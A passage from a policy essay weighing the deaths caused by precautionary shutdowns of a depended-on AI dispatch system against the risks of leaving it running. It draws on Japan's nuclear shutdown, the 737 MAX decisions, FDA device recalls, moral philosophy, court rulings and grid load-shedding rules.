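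Their study tries to measure that second risk in Japan. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, all of the country's reactors had stopped by May 2012. Power companies burned more imported coal, oil and gas instead, and household electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. Prices rose more where companies had relied more on nuclear power, and they rose in sudden steps because the government had to approve each increase, so the researchers could compare cities whose prices had risen by different amounts at different times. People used less electricity when it cost more, particularly in winter, and more of them died from very cold weather. The researchers estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold 28% of Japan's population, and over 4,500 in the whole country. By comparison, they cite a projection of 130 deaths from the accident's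 radiation.

The first version of the paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), concludes that the decision to stop nuclear production contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. A brief on the research from the Cato Institute (2020), an American libertarian think tank, adds an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant, which brings the accident's toll to about 1,360, slightly more than the extra deaths in the 21 cities. The paper's conclusion is therefore less certain, because it relies on extending the estimate to the rest of Japan, where people may heat their homes differently. The evacuation was also a precaution, and it seems to have killed far more people than the radiation did, although the radiation would presumably have killed more if everyone had stayed.

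The comparison is also flawed because stopping the reactors couldn't prevent an accident that had already happened. It could only lower the chance of another one, so the 4,500 deaths should be compared with pL for the next accident. If that accident would have killed 1,360 people, the shutdown caused more deaths than it prevented, even if the accident was otherwise certain to happen. If it would have killed 100,000, the shutdown was justified only if the chance of an accident during those four years was above 4.5%. The study doesn't estimate that chance. It does show fairly convincingly that C₀ was much larger than zero, which advocates of a precautionary shutdown can easily overlook because death certificates don't list electricity prices as a cause.

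Precaution does much less harm before a service depends on a system. The day before the region installed its dispatch system, the control room was still fully staffed, and declining to use the system would have given up only the lives it was expected to save. Three years later, a precautionary switch-off kills 200 people. The region can still be cautious in smaller ways, such as by using the highest plausible value of p in the formula instead of the middle one, or by paying for the fallback before anyone has found a fault.

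### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

Regulators in other fields have made this kind of decision using numerical estimates of risk. In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond, and in December its engineers estimated the risk that remained even after the directive. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft, they found that without a software repair, a fleet of 4,800 planes could have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA expected Boeing to have a repair by July 2019 and let the planes keep flying in the meantime. In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

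For the decision in December, p was the chance of a crash in the seven months before the repair, when the fleet was still small. The alarming estimate of fifteen crashes covered 4,800 planes over 30 years. Spread evenly, that is about one crash for every 9,400 years that a single plane spends in service. For a fleet of 387 planes, the size it had reached by the second crash, this rate implies roughly a 2% chance of a crash before July, or about four expected deaths.

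Counting only lives, that was still a strong reason to ground the planes. Grounding a few hundred airliners costs airlines a great deal of money but probably kills very few people, because passengers can take other planes. C₀ and the threshold were therefore both close to zero. In this sense, the MAX was a much easier case than an embedded AI system.

The FAA's own guidelines required at least an airworthiness directive, a binding safety order, when a measure called fleet risk exceeded 0.02, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The December estimate was far above that. But the emergency order to pilots was already such a directive, so the agency could meet the guideline without grounding any planes. According to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019), the agency said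 it had used the estimate to validate its warning to pilots. A threshold like this requires an agency to act, but the agency still has to judge whether it has done enough.

The estimate was probably also too low. It assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly if MCAS misfired. The House Transportation Committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator, when FAA guidance expected a reaction within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this. If one pilot in ten would have failed, and the rest of the estimate was right, the chance of a crash before July was closer to 20% than 2%.

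The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found in their *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) that this was a general weakness of the FAA's method. Some inputs rested on limited data or engineers' judgment, the method had no proper way to assess how reliably crews would act, and its handbook gave no guidance on uncertainty. The discussion in December might have been different if the estimate had been "2%, but perhaps 20%".

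It might also have reached more senior people. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis. The National Academies recommended that the agency's administrator and senior staff know and understand such results when the consequences could be serious. In the ambulance region, too, an engineer's careful estimate of p can't inform the decision if the authorizer never sees it. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more planes between the two crashes, so the number of people at risk and the cost of a grounding both grew.

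After the second crash, an FAA engineer drafted a new estimate that put the fleet risk at over 13 times the agency's guideline, according to Shepardson's Reuters report on a 2023 review by the Transportation Department's inspector general. An FAA official took this to mean a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. The December estimate would have implied about 0.7% for the same fleet over the same period. The increase roughly follows Bayes' rule, because a second crash so soon after the first was very unlikely if the planes were as safe as the December estimate suggested.

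The FAA still didn't ground the planes at once. West Hawaii Today's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023) reports that individual engineers in Seattle recommended a grounding, and that the draft estimate was never finished or reviewed by managers. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* says the same review found that the agency was waiting for more detailed data and had not overridden internal recommendations. Both accounts may be fair. With a 25% risk over 60 days, each extra day of flying carried about a 0.5% chance of a crash, or slightly less than one expected death. That is a small expected loss for a day's wait for useful data, but the data could save few lives because a grounding would have caused so few deaths. It might have spared the airlines an unnecessary grounding. The inspector general later recommended that the FAA document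 how it makes urgent decisions like this, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site.

### Medical devices that patients need

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more often has the ambulance region's problem, because taking a faulty medical device off the market can harm the patients who need it. *Factors to Consider Regarding Benefit-Risk in Medical Device Product Availability* (2016), the FDA's nonbinding guidance, sets no numerical threshold. It lists factors for staff to consider: how much good the device does, how severe and likely the harm is, how uncertain both are, and whether patients have an alternative. Staff should also consider "whether patients are better off if the device is or is not available", which is close to comparing C₀ with pL in words. If the benefit is high, the risk is low and there is no good alternative, the FDA may leave a faulty device in use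 while the manufacturer works on a lasting correction.

One of the FDA's examples, all of which it describes as hypothetical or simplified, is a coated implant that reduces blood clots by more than 80%. No comparable treatment exists. In the first few months of wide use, surgeons implant 3,000 of the devices and report three malfunctions, each causing some blood loss but no serious injury. Removing the product would mean cancelling hundreds of operations. The manufacturer proposes to leave it on the market, warn customers, add to the instructions, and keep counting malfunctions. The FDA agrees after considering how surgeons can deal with the malfunction during an operation and what a representative sample of patients would prefer. It still classifies the action as a recall, which in FDA usage can mean a correction as well as a removal.

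The FDA lists uncertainty as a separate factor in this decision. After 3,000 implants without a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about one serious injury per 1,000 implants, by a standard statistical rule. Even at that rate, patients at high risk of clots would probably be better off with the device than without it, so the decision doesn't depend on assuming a lower one. The FAA's decision in December 2018 would have been much harder to defend under a similarly pessimistic estimate.

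In another of the FDA's examples, a home pregnancy test gives too many false positives. Shops sell plenty of similar tests that work, so the manufacturer removes the affected batches. Whether people have a fallback matters as much here as how serious the fault is.

Without a number, outsiders have a harder time telling whether the FDA has judged two cases by the same standard, and the guidance warns that similar situations may end differently. The approach also suits devices that harm one patient at a time, since the FDA can reconsider as the number of harmed patients rises. The ambulance region could treat its false bed list this way, because those deaths happen one at a time and staff can trace at least some of them. It couldn't do the same with the feared corruption of drug doses, where thousands of people might already have received the wrong dose by the time anyone noticed the first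 case.

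## May anyone authorize a shutdown that is sure to kill?

Under the threshold formula, the almost certain deaths of 200 people tonight are no worse than a 0.4% chance that 50,000 will die later. Many people would reject that. The feared corruption of drug doses will probably never happen, and if it doesn't, the region's shutdown will have killed 200 people without protecting anyone.

The objection is stronger when different people bear the two risks. Suppose the country has 60 million people and the chance of catastrophe is 0.38%, the point at which waiting and switching off would each lead to 200 deaths on average. If the region switches off tonight, each of its two million residents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying as a result. If it waits, their chance is about 1 in 120,000, including the risk from the later, orderly removal. Switching off tonight would make the residents' risk twelve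 times higher in order to make people elsewhere safer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes an argument by Charlotte Franziska Unruh that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the act raises somebody's risk beforehand. This switch-off clearly does that, so a lot depends on whether it counts as doing harm.

### Killing, letting die and withdrawing aid

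In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) uses two duties to explain the common belief that killing is worse than letting die. People have a duty not to injure others and a duty to help them, and the first is generally stricter. The driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between hitting five people and hitting one will injure somebody either way, so he should steer towards the one. Foot thinks a judge may not frame and execute an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot, because he would be injuring one person to help others. A hospital that can use its whole supply of a drug to save one patient or divide it among five is only choosing whom to help, so it should save the five.

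In the ambulance case, the callers are dying of strokes and heart attacks that the region didn't cause. In her later work, Foot counts starting a harmful sequence of events or keeping it going as doing harm, and removing a barrier to it or failing to stop it as allowing harm. Switching off the dispatch system removes a barrier, so it allows harm, but corrupted drug doses would be an injury caused by the region's own machine. For Foot, then, the objection may rank the duties in the wrong order, since the region's stricter duty is to avoid poisoning 50,000 patients. But the poisoning is unlikely and the delays are nearly certain, and Foot gives no rule for weighing a small chance of breaking the stricter duty against a near certainty of breaking the weaker one.

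Removing a barrier can also look much like killing. In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, Jeff McMahan (1993) imagines a firefighter who puts a net under someone jumping from a burning building and then goes to help elsewhere. When the jumper's enemy pulls the net away and the jumper dies, the enemy seems to have killed him. In another of McMahan's cases, an accountant is about to give away a tenth of a client's income by mistake, which would save lives in a poor village. The client phones to stop the donation, and seems only to have let the villagers die.

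McMahan explains the difference by arguing that people who withdraw aid let others die if they provided the aid themselves and it either still depended on them or had not yet begun to work, and that otherwise they kill. The enemy didn't provide the net, which needed nothing more from anyone, so withdrawing it counts as killing.

### The supplier, the operator and the state

A supplier that runs the dispatch model on its own computers provides aid with every call, so on McMahan's account it lets callers die, rather than kills them, if it stops serving the region. However, McMahan's 1993 article adds the condition that the provider must not have caused the person's need for help (quoted in full in Persson and Savulescu, 2005, *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*). The supplier caused nobody's stroke, but callers need its system because the region bought it and then let its dispatchers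 go. McMahan's cases mostly involve one rescuer and a few victims, and they don't show whether selling a product that customers come to depend on counts as causing the need. He later dropped the condition and argued that stopping the aid is still letting die, but that an earlier act that created the need may have been a killing. On that version, the supplier's most serious wrong, if any, may have been to encourage the region to do without dispatchers.

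An installed copy is different because it runs on the region's machines and needs nothing from the supplier. A supplier that disabled it remotely would be more like the enemy who removes the net. McMahan holds that aid still depends on its provider if it uses what properly belongs to the provider, and the supplier may own the model's weights. But the region has paid for the right to use them, so it is unclear whose aid this is.

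The operator seems to have the easiest case, since the ambulance service runs the dispatch system with its own staff and budget and would be withdrawing its own aid. But this excuse is weaker because the service has a duty to its callers, whose taxes may have paid for the system. Foot points out that a man who deliberately lets his child starve may be guilty of murder, because he had a duty to feed the child.

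On McMahan's account, a national government that neither built the system nor pays for it would kill by ordering the shutdown, because it would be removing someone else's aid. He makes an exception for people who act on the provider's behalf, such as a doctor who disconnects a patient at the provider's request, but a government that forces an unwilling company to stop is hardly acting on its behalf. A health authority that funds the ambulances could give the same order and would only be letting people die. It is hard to believe that the difference between killing and letting die depends on who funds the ambulances.

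Persson and Savulescu think this kind of result shows a flaw in McMahan's account. Deciding whose resources are keeping someone alive requires deciding who may take them away, so a moral judgment is already built into what should be a description. On their view, people let something happen only if it would also have happened had they made no decision. All three parties would therefore cause the callers' deaths, although the disease would be what killed them. But Persson and Savulescu find it absurd that withdrawing aid could be forbidden when never giving it would have been permissible, and they don't conclude that withdrawal is wrong.

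That argument is weaker for an embedded system. Before the region installed its AI, callers had a fully staffed control room. If the region switches the AI off tonight, callers will have neither the AI nor a fully staffed control room, so they will be worse off than if the region had never installed the AI.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that removing a barrier to harm always counts as doing harm, and others hold that it always counts as allowing harm. Barry and Øverland put such removals in a separate category, harder to justify than allowing harm but easier to justify than doing it. A shutdown probably fits this category best. If so, authorizing one requires a stronger reason than declining to install the system would, but not as strong a reason as sending out poisoned drugs would.

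### Deaths that are no part of the plan

The *doctrine of double effect* offers another way to distinguish a shutdown from a killing. Foot defines it as the view that people may sometimes knowingly cause a harm that they would not be allowed to aim at, either as an end or as a means. In her riot case, the judge's plan works only if the innocent man dies. The tram driver would be glad if the man on the track jumped clear, because nothing he is trying to do depends on that man's death.

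The region is like the driver because the switch-off would still have removed the danger if every caller had survived the night. In Foot's example, trapped cave explorers blow up the fat man blocking their exit and say they only wanted him out of the way. His death is so closely tied to the explosion that calling it a side effect is sophistry. The callers' deaths are less closely tied to the switch-off, because a slower ambulance may still arrive in time.

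The verdict would change if whoever ordered the shutdown needed the disruption to achieve their goal. For example, a government might cut off a rival country's dispatch system so that public suffering would force concessions. The callers' suffering would then be a means, even if nobody wanted any particular caller to die.

A harm isn't acceptable just because nobody intended it. Foot mentions merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. They didn't want their customers to die, but they were still murderers. Supporters of the doctrine require a good enough reason for accepting the harm, so it still matters how many people are at risk and how likely the danger is.

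Foot also doubts that intention explains much. She imagines a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas, but making it would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. His death would be a side effect, but making the gas still seems wrong, because the hospital would be injuring him to help the others. Switching off ambulance dispatch is more like moving a scarce drug from one patient to others. Abruptly switching off an AI system that controls a chemical plant could be much closer to the gas case if the stop itself released something poisonous.

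### The hijacked aircraft

German law briefly allowed the government to give an order that was sure to kill. In 2003, an armed man hijacked a small aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt. Partly in response to this and to the attacks of September 11, 2001, Germany adopted a law, dated January 2005, that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane. Only the defence minister or the minister's deputy could give the order, and only if attempts to warn and divert the plane had failed, there was no other way to stop it, and it appeared that someone was going to use it to kill people. Six people who often flew challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared it void.

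The judgment also addresses who may decide. The German constitution allows the armed forces to help in a disaster but not with military weapons, and it requires a decision by the whole cabinet when a disaster affects several states. The law would usually have left this decision to one minister because time would be short. The court held that urgency didn't justify letting one minister decide instead of the whole cabinet.

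The larger part of the court's reasoning concerns human dignity. The passengers and crew would be unable to influence what happened to them, and the state would kill them to save others. That would treat them as "mere objects", which the constitution forbids however many lives would be saved. The court rejected the argument that the passengers were going to die anyway, because a life has the same protection however little of it remains, and because officials on the ground could rarely be sure that the passengers would die. It said the idea that passengers accept this risk when they board is a preposterous fiction. The state must also protect the people on the ground, but only by constitutional means. The court had no such objection to shooting down a plane carrying only attackers, since they could turn back at any time.

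The dispatch case differs from this one in important ways. The minister would order a missile fired at a plane with known people inside it, whereas the region would withdraw a service, and nobody can say tonight which callers will die. Neighbours could drive some callers to hospital. The Federal Constitutional Court also gives the state wide discretion in how it fulfils its duty to protect life, and the region owes that duty both to its callers and to the patients who might receive wrong doses.

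The judgment could still apply even though nobody intends the callers to die. Nobody needs the passengers to die either, since shooting down an empty plane would serve the minister's purpose just as well, yet the court found that the state would be using them. The court's idea of treating someone as an object is therefore broader than the idea of using someone as a means in the doctrine of double effect.

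A closer comparison is with people on the ground whom falling wreckage might kill. The court didn't strike the law down because of them, but said the minister would have to consider them each time. It also noted evidence from the hearing that nobody should shoot a plane down over a densely populated area if this was certain to harm people below. The same reasoning would probably allow a law that creates a power to order shutdowns, but could still rule out an order that was sure to kill. A German court might treat shutdowns differently, because wreckage injures people whereas a shutdown withdraws help, but none has had to decide.

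### The Moscow theatre siege

Armed Chechen separatists took over a Moscow theatre in October 2002 and held over 900 hostages, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Finogenov and Others v. Russia (dec.)* (2010). On the fourth day, Russian forces released a gas into the building to knock the hostage-takers unconscious, and then stormed it. The case note *Finogenov v Russia* counts 129 deaths, from gunshots or the gas.

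The relatives argued that Russia had violated the right to life. In *Case of Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights examined the decision to use the gas and the rescue that followed separately, and by different standards. It applied the usual test, that lethal force must be "absolutely necessary", less strictly to the storming because officials had little time, no control inside the building and good reason to fear that the hostage-takers would blow it up. The court accepted that the gas was possibly lethal but found its use not disproportionate. It also said the case differed from the German one because the gas wasn't meant to kill and left the hostages a high chance of survival, which depended on how well the rescue worked.

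The European Court of Human Rights was much stricter about the rescue, and found that Russia had violated the right to life by failing to prepare it properly. Officials had had about two days to prepare, they controlled the area outside the theatre, and they knew that many hostages might be hurt. But they had planned for gunshot and blast wounds, so they had mostly sent extra surgeons to hospitals that needed poisoning specialists. Nobody seems to have told the medics about the gas until the evacuation was nearly over. Most of the unconscious hostages stayed in the gas-filled hall for more than an hour. Some buses carried critically ill people without a medic. One hospital received 213 victims within half an hour, while the nearest, 20 metres from the theatre, received far fewer than planned. About 60 of those who died showed no sign of having been treated before they reached hospital.

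A court that followed this reasoning might be lenient towards a health authority that switched off its dispatch system at night on poor information. It would probably be much less lenient about the lack of a fallback, because the region has had three years to prepare one, controls its own staffing, and can easily foresee that callers will need ambulances after a switch-off. The judges wrote that the more predictable a hazard is, the greater the duty to protect people from it. The fallback may also affect whether the switch-off itself is lawful, since the gas was acceptable partly because a good rescue could have saved most of the hostages. Without dispatchers to take over, the callers' position is closer to that of the passengers on the plane.

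The ruling also bears on whether an authorizer may keep a planned shutdown secret from hospitals, for instance because an attacker controlling the system could react. The judges didn't criticize the security services for keeping the gas secret beforehand, but saw no good reason to keep it from medics once it was in use, when there were still at least ninety minutes to adjust. By the same reasoning, an authorizer should tell hospitals about a shutdown no later than when it begins.

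None of this applies directly to the supplier, because the European Convention on Human Rights binds states. The judges were also reviewing a use of force, and another court might see a shutdown as a failure to protect people. The duty to protect life arises only when officials knew or should have known of a real and immediate risk to life, and it can't impose an impossible burden on them.

### The reply from the numbers

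A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would say that all this gives too much weight to how people die. Rachels, in *Killing and Starving to Death*, argues that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. McMahan also doubts that how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than a whole life that could have been saved. If the chance of catastrophe is 3%, waiting leads to about 1,500 deaths on average and switching off leads to 200. An authorizer who refuses to switch the system off in that case puts the callers' lives ahead of the lives of many more patients.

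Warren Quinn, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, has a good argument against directly killing some people to benefit others. He argues that if others may kill a person whenever they gain more than that person loses, then people's bodies don't really belong to them. This argument protects the callers less, because they don't own the dispatch system. They have a strong claim to an ambulance service, but probably not to one that puts everybody else's drugs at risk.

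Elizabeth Anscombe gives a different answer in a short reply printed after Foot's article. She thinks a doctor who gives all of a scarce drug to one patient, when it could have saved five others, wrongs none of the five, because the doctor didn't owe the drug to any of them. On this view, saving more people is a good reason to act but not always a duty. This might excuse an authorizer who kept the dispatch system running for the callers' sake, although the patients could still complain if the authorizer's own machine poisoned them.

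Foot leaves open what people may do to one person when a great many others are at risk, so someone who shares her view could still use the formula but give extra weight to deaths caused by removal. Counting each such death as three would raise the threshold from 0.38% to about 1.1%. Nobody has shown that three is the right number, but stating the weight openly is better than hiding the same judgment in an estimate of the risk.

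### Necessity as a defence to a criminal charge

If prosecuted, the official who gave the order might first deny having killed anyone. *Two Ways to Kill a Patient* (Bronner 2018) describes the standard view in medicine that a doctor who withdraws life-sustaining treatment allows the patient to die. Britain's highest court took this view in 1993, when it let doctors remove the feeding tube of Tony Bland, who was in a persistent vegetative state. But the judges thought that treatment could no longer improve Bland's condition, whereas most of the callers would benefit from an ambulance.

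If that failed, the official could plead *necessity*, the defence that breaking the law was the only way to prevent something worse. English courts have been reluctant to accept it for murder. In 1884, two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, were convicted of murder for killing a cabin boy to eat, although they believed they would otherwise starve. Their death sentences were commuted to six months in prison. In 2000, however, the Court of Appeal let surgeons separate conjoined twins, although the weaker one would die, because otherwise both would. One of the judges, Lord Justice Brooke, relied on necessity, but he required that the act be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, and a 0.38% chance of catastrophe is far from inevitable.

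American law can be more flexible. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many states have drawn on, allows the necessity defence when the harm avoided is greater than the harm the law in question is meant to prevent, unless the legislature has plainly excluded it. This leaves more room to argue that a shutdown was justified because it saved more lives than it took, although some states have adopted narrower versions of the defence.

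Where the law allows it, necessity is a defence for someone who has already acted. It doesn't give anyone the right to order a shutdown or oblige a supplier to obey. The German judges similarly held that parliament could not authorize in advance the killing of innocent passengers, but left open how the criminal law should treat a minister who ordered it anyway. Whether the families should receive compensation is a separate question.

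Under the Model Penal Code, someone who negligently brought about the choice between two harms also can't plead necessity against a charge that requires only negligence, such as negligent homicide. An official who let the last experienced dispatchers go without arranging a fallback might therefore be right to switch the system off and still have no necessity defence for the deaths that followed.

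## Grid load shedding: harm authorized in advance

*Load shedding* means deliberately cutting power to some customers to prevent the collapse of the whole grid. It is probably the most developed example of *pre-authorization*, which is permission given in advance to act when a stated trigger occurs. A control-room operator who blacks out a suburb doesn't have to plead necessity afterwards, because the rules of her job allowed it before the emergency began. People can die in these cuts, as some Texans did in 2021. US rules still leave the decision to control-room operators, because a grid can collapse faster than anyone could reach a government official.

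### Why a grid must cut some customers

Power stations have to produce electricity at the moment somebody uses it, except for what batteries and reservoirs can store. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains what happens when they can't. Generators on a North American grid turn in step, so that the current alternates 60 times a second, a frequency of 60 hertz. If customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls across the grid. Small variations are normal, but a large drop makes turbines vibrate and can damage their blades. Protective equipment therefore disconnects a generator before it breaks, but this removes supply when the grid is already short, so the frequency falls further and more generators disconnect.

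Suppose customers want 100 units of power and the generators can supply only 90. If the operator cuts off a tenth of the demand, the other nine tenths keep their power. If she doesn't, everyone may lose power within minutes. That outage would last much longer than a deliberate cut, because most power stations need outside electricity to restart. Engineers would have to begin with a few stations that can start on their own and reconnect the rest piece by piece.

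A shortage can also be local. A line that carries too much current heats up, sags and may touch a tree. When it shuts off, its current moves to neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. Voltage falls in the area, but the frequency of the whole grid can stay normal until it is too late to stop the overloads from spreading.

### Who cuts the power, and on what signal

In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards that companies running the grid must follow, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

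The fastest cuts are automatic. Nobody has to approve them when they happen, and there would be no time to do so. A relay at a substation measures the frequency and disconnects a group of customers if it falls below a set value. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* standard (PRC-006-5) describes such schemes as "last resort system preservation measures" and requires planners to design them for a shortage of up to 25% of demand. Settings vary by region. When the 2021 storm hit Texas, relays there were set to cut at least 5% of demand at 59.3 hertz, another 10% at 58.9 and another 10% at 58.5.

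Operators try to act before the relays do. NERC's emergency rules define three levels of alert. At the first, all available generation is in use. At the second, the operator is asking customers to use less or calling on those who have agreed to be interrupted. At the third, cuts to ordinary customers are under way or about to start. Another NERC standard, TOP-001, requires the company running the high-voltage lines to keep its area reliable, either by acting directly or by instructing others. Those who receive an instruction must follow it unless it is physically impossible, unsafe or illegal. The engineer on shift can therefore order a blackout without a director's approval, and the local utility can't refuse merely because it disagrees.

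The emergency standard now in force, EOP-011-4, requires a plan for manual cuts that operators can carry out quickly enough to help. The plan must also limit the overlap between the circuits that operators cut by hand and those that relays cut automatically. Otherwise, an operator might cut the relays' circuits first, leaving the relays little to disconnect if the frequency kept falling.

When a grid operator orders cuts, it usually tells each utility how many megawatts to drop, and the utility picks the circuits. After perhaps half an hour, the utility restores those circuits and cuts others, so that no neighbourhood goes without power for long. States and utilities keep lists of customers to protect, such as hospitals, police stations and waterworks. Protection generally applies to a whole circuit, so the houses next to a hospital tend to keep power too. Someone with a ventilator at home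 can often register with the utility, but may receive only a warning, because the utility can't easily spare one house on a circuit.

### Ohio, August 2003

On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, voltages were low on FirstEnergy's grid around Cleveland and Akron, and one of the company's operators was phoning power stations for help. "We're sagging all over the system," the operator told one of them. Then the software that should have alerted the control room to failures stopped working. According to the logs, one operator knew this by 14:14, while a colleague at another desk learned of it an hour and a half later.

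Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines touched trees and shut off. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines, until a fourth, Sammis-Star, overloaded and shut off at 16:05:57. From then on, the failure spread by itself. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had stopped. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand.

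The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force used a computer model to find how large a cut would have prevented this. Dropping 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star failed would have reduced the load on that line from 120% of its rating to 101%. It would also have raised the voltage at one end of the line from 90.8% of normal to 95.9%, just above the 95% minimum. Alison Silverstein, one of the investigators, said the blackout would then have been "a local Ohio problem", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*.

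The necessary cut, 1,500 megawatts, was only about 2.4% of the demand that the blackout affected. If the harm from a power cut is roughly proportional to its size, then by the earlier formula the cut was worthwhile once the chance of the larger blackout passed 2.4%. The real threshold was probably lower, since power stayed off for up to four days in some places and a planned cut could have been much shorter. But the 1,500-megawatt figure comes from hindsight. The amount needed was growing rapidly as lines failed, so an operator that afternoon would have had to guess it.

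FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding, and its operators didn't try to cut customers off by hand. Frequency relays would not have helped, because the frequency stayed close to normal until the cascade began. The safe limit for the Sammis-Star line was also in doubt. FirstEnergy used an emergency rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a measure of how much power a line carries), while a neighbouring company and two regional coordinators used 1,076.

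The Task Force recommended that lawmakers and regulators protect operators from lawsuits when they shed load under approved guidelines, and say publicly that such cuts are not a sign of operator failure. It warned that operators might otherwise hesitate. The advice is sensible, but hesitation doesn't seem to have been the main problem in Ohio. The control room operators lacked a clear picture of their own grid, and legal protection wouldn't have helped them because they didn't know that three lines were down.

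NERC ordered FirstEnergy to be able to reduce demand in the Cleveland-Akron area by 1,500 megawatts within ten minutes of an instruction. Either FirstEnergy's operator or the regional coordinator could give that instruction, so the plan no longer depended on one control room noticing the danger. FirstEnergy also had to write down what counts as an emergency, how to restore power afterwards, and how to keep customers' phone calls away from the staff running the grid. The Task Force wanted FirstEnergy to explain the plan to the affected communities and to test its emergency communications in a joint drill with neighbouring grids.

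### Texas, February 2021

Texas operators did cut power in time in February 2021. Freezing weather had shut down much of the state's generation. For over two days, an average of 34,000 megawatts was out of service, nearly half the record winter demand, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). Shortly before 2 a.m. on February 15, the frequency fell to 59.302 hertz, barely above the level at which automatic relays would have started cutting off customers. It stayed below 59.4 hertz for just over four minutes. After nine minutes below that level, protective equipment could have begun disconnecting more generators, and the whole Texas grid might have collapsed. The operators prevented this by ordering successive blocks of cuts.

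The cuts reached 20,000 megawatts in Texas. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. The utilities had to cut so much that, after setting aside the circuits with protected customers and those reserved for automatic relays, many had few others left to switch off in exchange. Rotation broke down, and the people already without power stayed without it. Each protected customer makes the cuts longer or more frequent for those who aren't protected, though the effect is slight unless the emergency is large.

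Some gas facilities were also missing from the lists. Much of the state's electricity comes from gas, and the equipment that collects gas and moves it through pipelines often runs on electricity. Utilities cut power to some of these facilities without knowing that power stations depended on them. Those stations then received less gas and produced less electricity, which forced further cuts. Some gas facilities had joined programmes that paid them to switch off when the grid was short of power. Frozen wells and equipment also reduced the gas supply. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP–011–4 and TOP–002–5* notes that gas supply problems were the second-largest cause of the generator failures in 2021.

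Texas adopted a map of its critical gas and electricity facilities in April 2022, according to FERC and NERC's follow-up later that year. In February 2024, FERC approved the reliability standard EOP-011-4. Companies that run transmission lines must now consider how load shedding would affect the gas facilities the grid depends on, according to Texas RE's *Extreme Weather Reliability and Compliance*. The standard also applies to more companies than before, including some local distributors.

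A utility could easily make a similar mistake with AI. Its protected list might include the ambulance control room and every hospital in the region, but not the data centre 300 miles away that runs the dispatch model. If the utility cut power to the data centre and the backup supply failed, the control room would still have electricity but couldn't use the model. The data-centre company might not know that ambulances depend on it either. An operator of an embedded AI system therefore needs to find out where the model runs, and tell the utility there, before anyone has to choose which circuits to cut.

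### Federal emergency orders

Most load shedding needs no government order, but the US Energy Department has emergency powers under the Federal Power Act.

Section 202(c) allows the Energy Secretary to act in wartime or in an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or fuel, or another cause. The Secretary can require companies to connect their facilities temporarily, and to generate, deliver or transmit electricity in whatever way will best meet the emergency. These orders have mostly kept power flowing. During the 2021 storm, for example, one let Texas power stations exceed their pollution limits. An order that conflicts with environmental law expires within 90 days unless the Secretary renews it.

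Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, applies to a "grid security emergency", which can be a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a geomagnetic (solar) storm or a physical attack that endangers equipment critical to the grid or to military bases. The president must first declare the emergency in writing. The Energy Secretary can then order emergency measures to protect or restore that equipment, without notice or a hearing if necessary. The orders can bind the equipment's owners, operators and users, and last up to 15 days unless the president renews the declaration.

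Under 202(c), one official both finds that there is an emergency and issues the order, while under 215A the president must make the finding before the Secretary decides how to respond. The extra step may slow the response, but it prevents the official with the more drastic power from deciding alone when to use it. Neither section appears to cover the ambulance region's problem, because a dispatch system that lists empty beds as full doesn't threaten the electricity supply.

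In October 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the emergency power to reduce the risk of blackouts in the mid-Atlantic states (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions*, 2026). The order allowed the grid operator to direct large customers to use their backup power if necessary (Combs, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, 2026). A data centre that follows such an instruction stops drawing power from the grid, but its computers can keep running. That is the intended result when electricity is short, but it would be useless if the problem were the software on the computers.

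### Data centres as customers to cut

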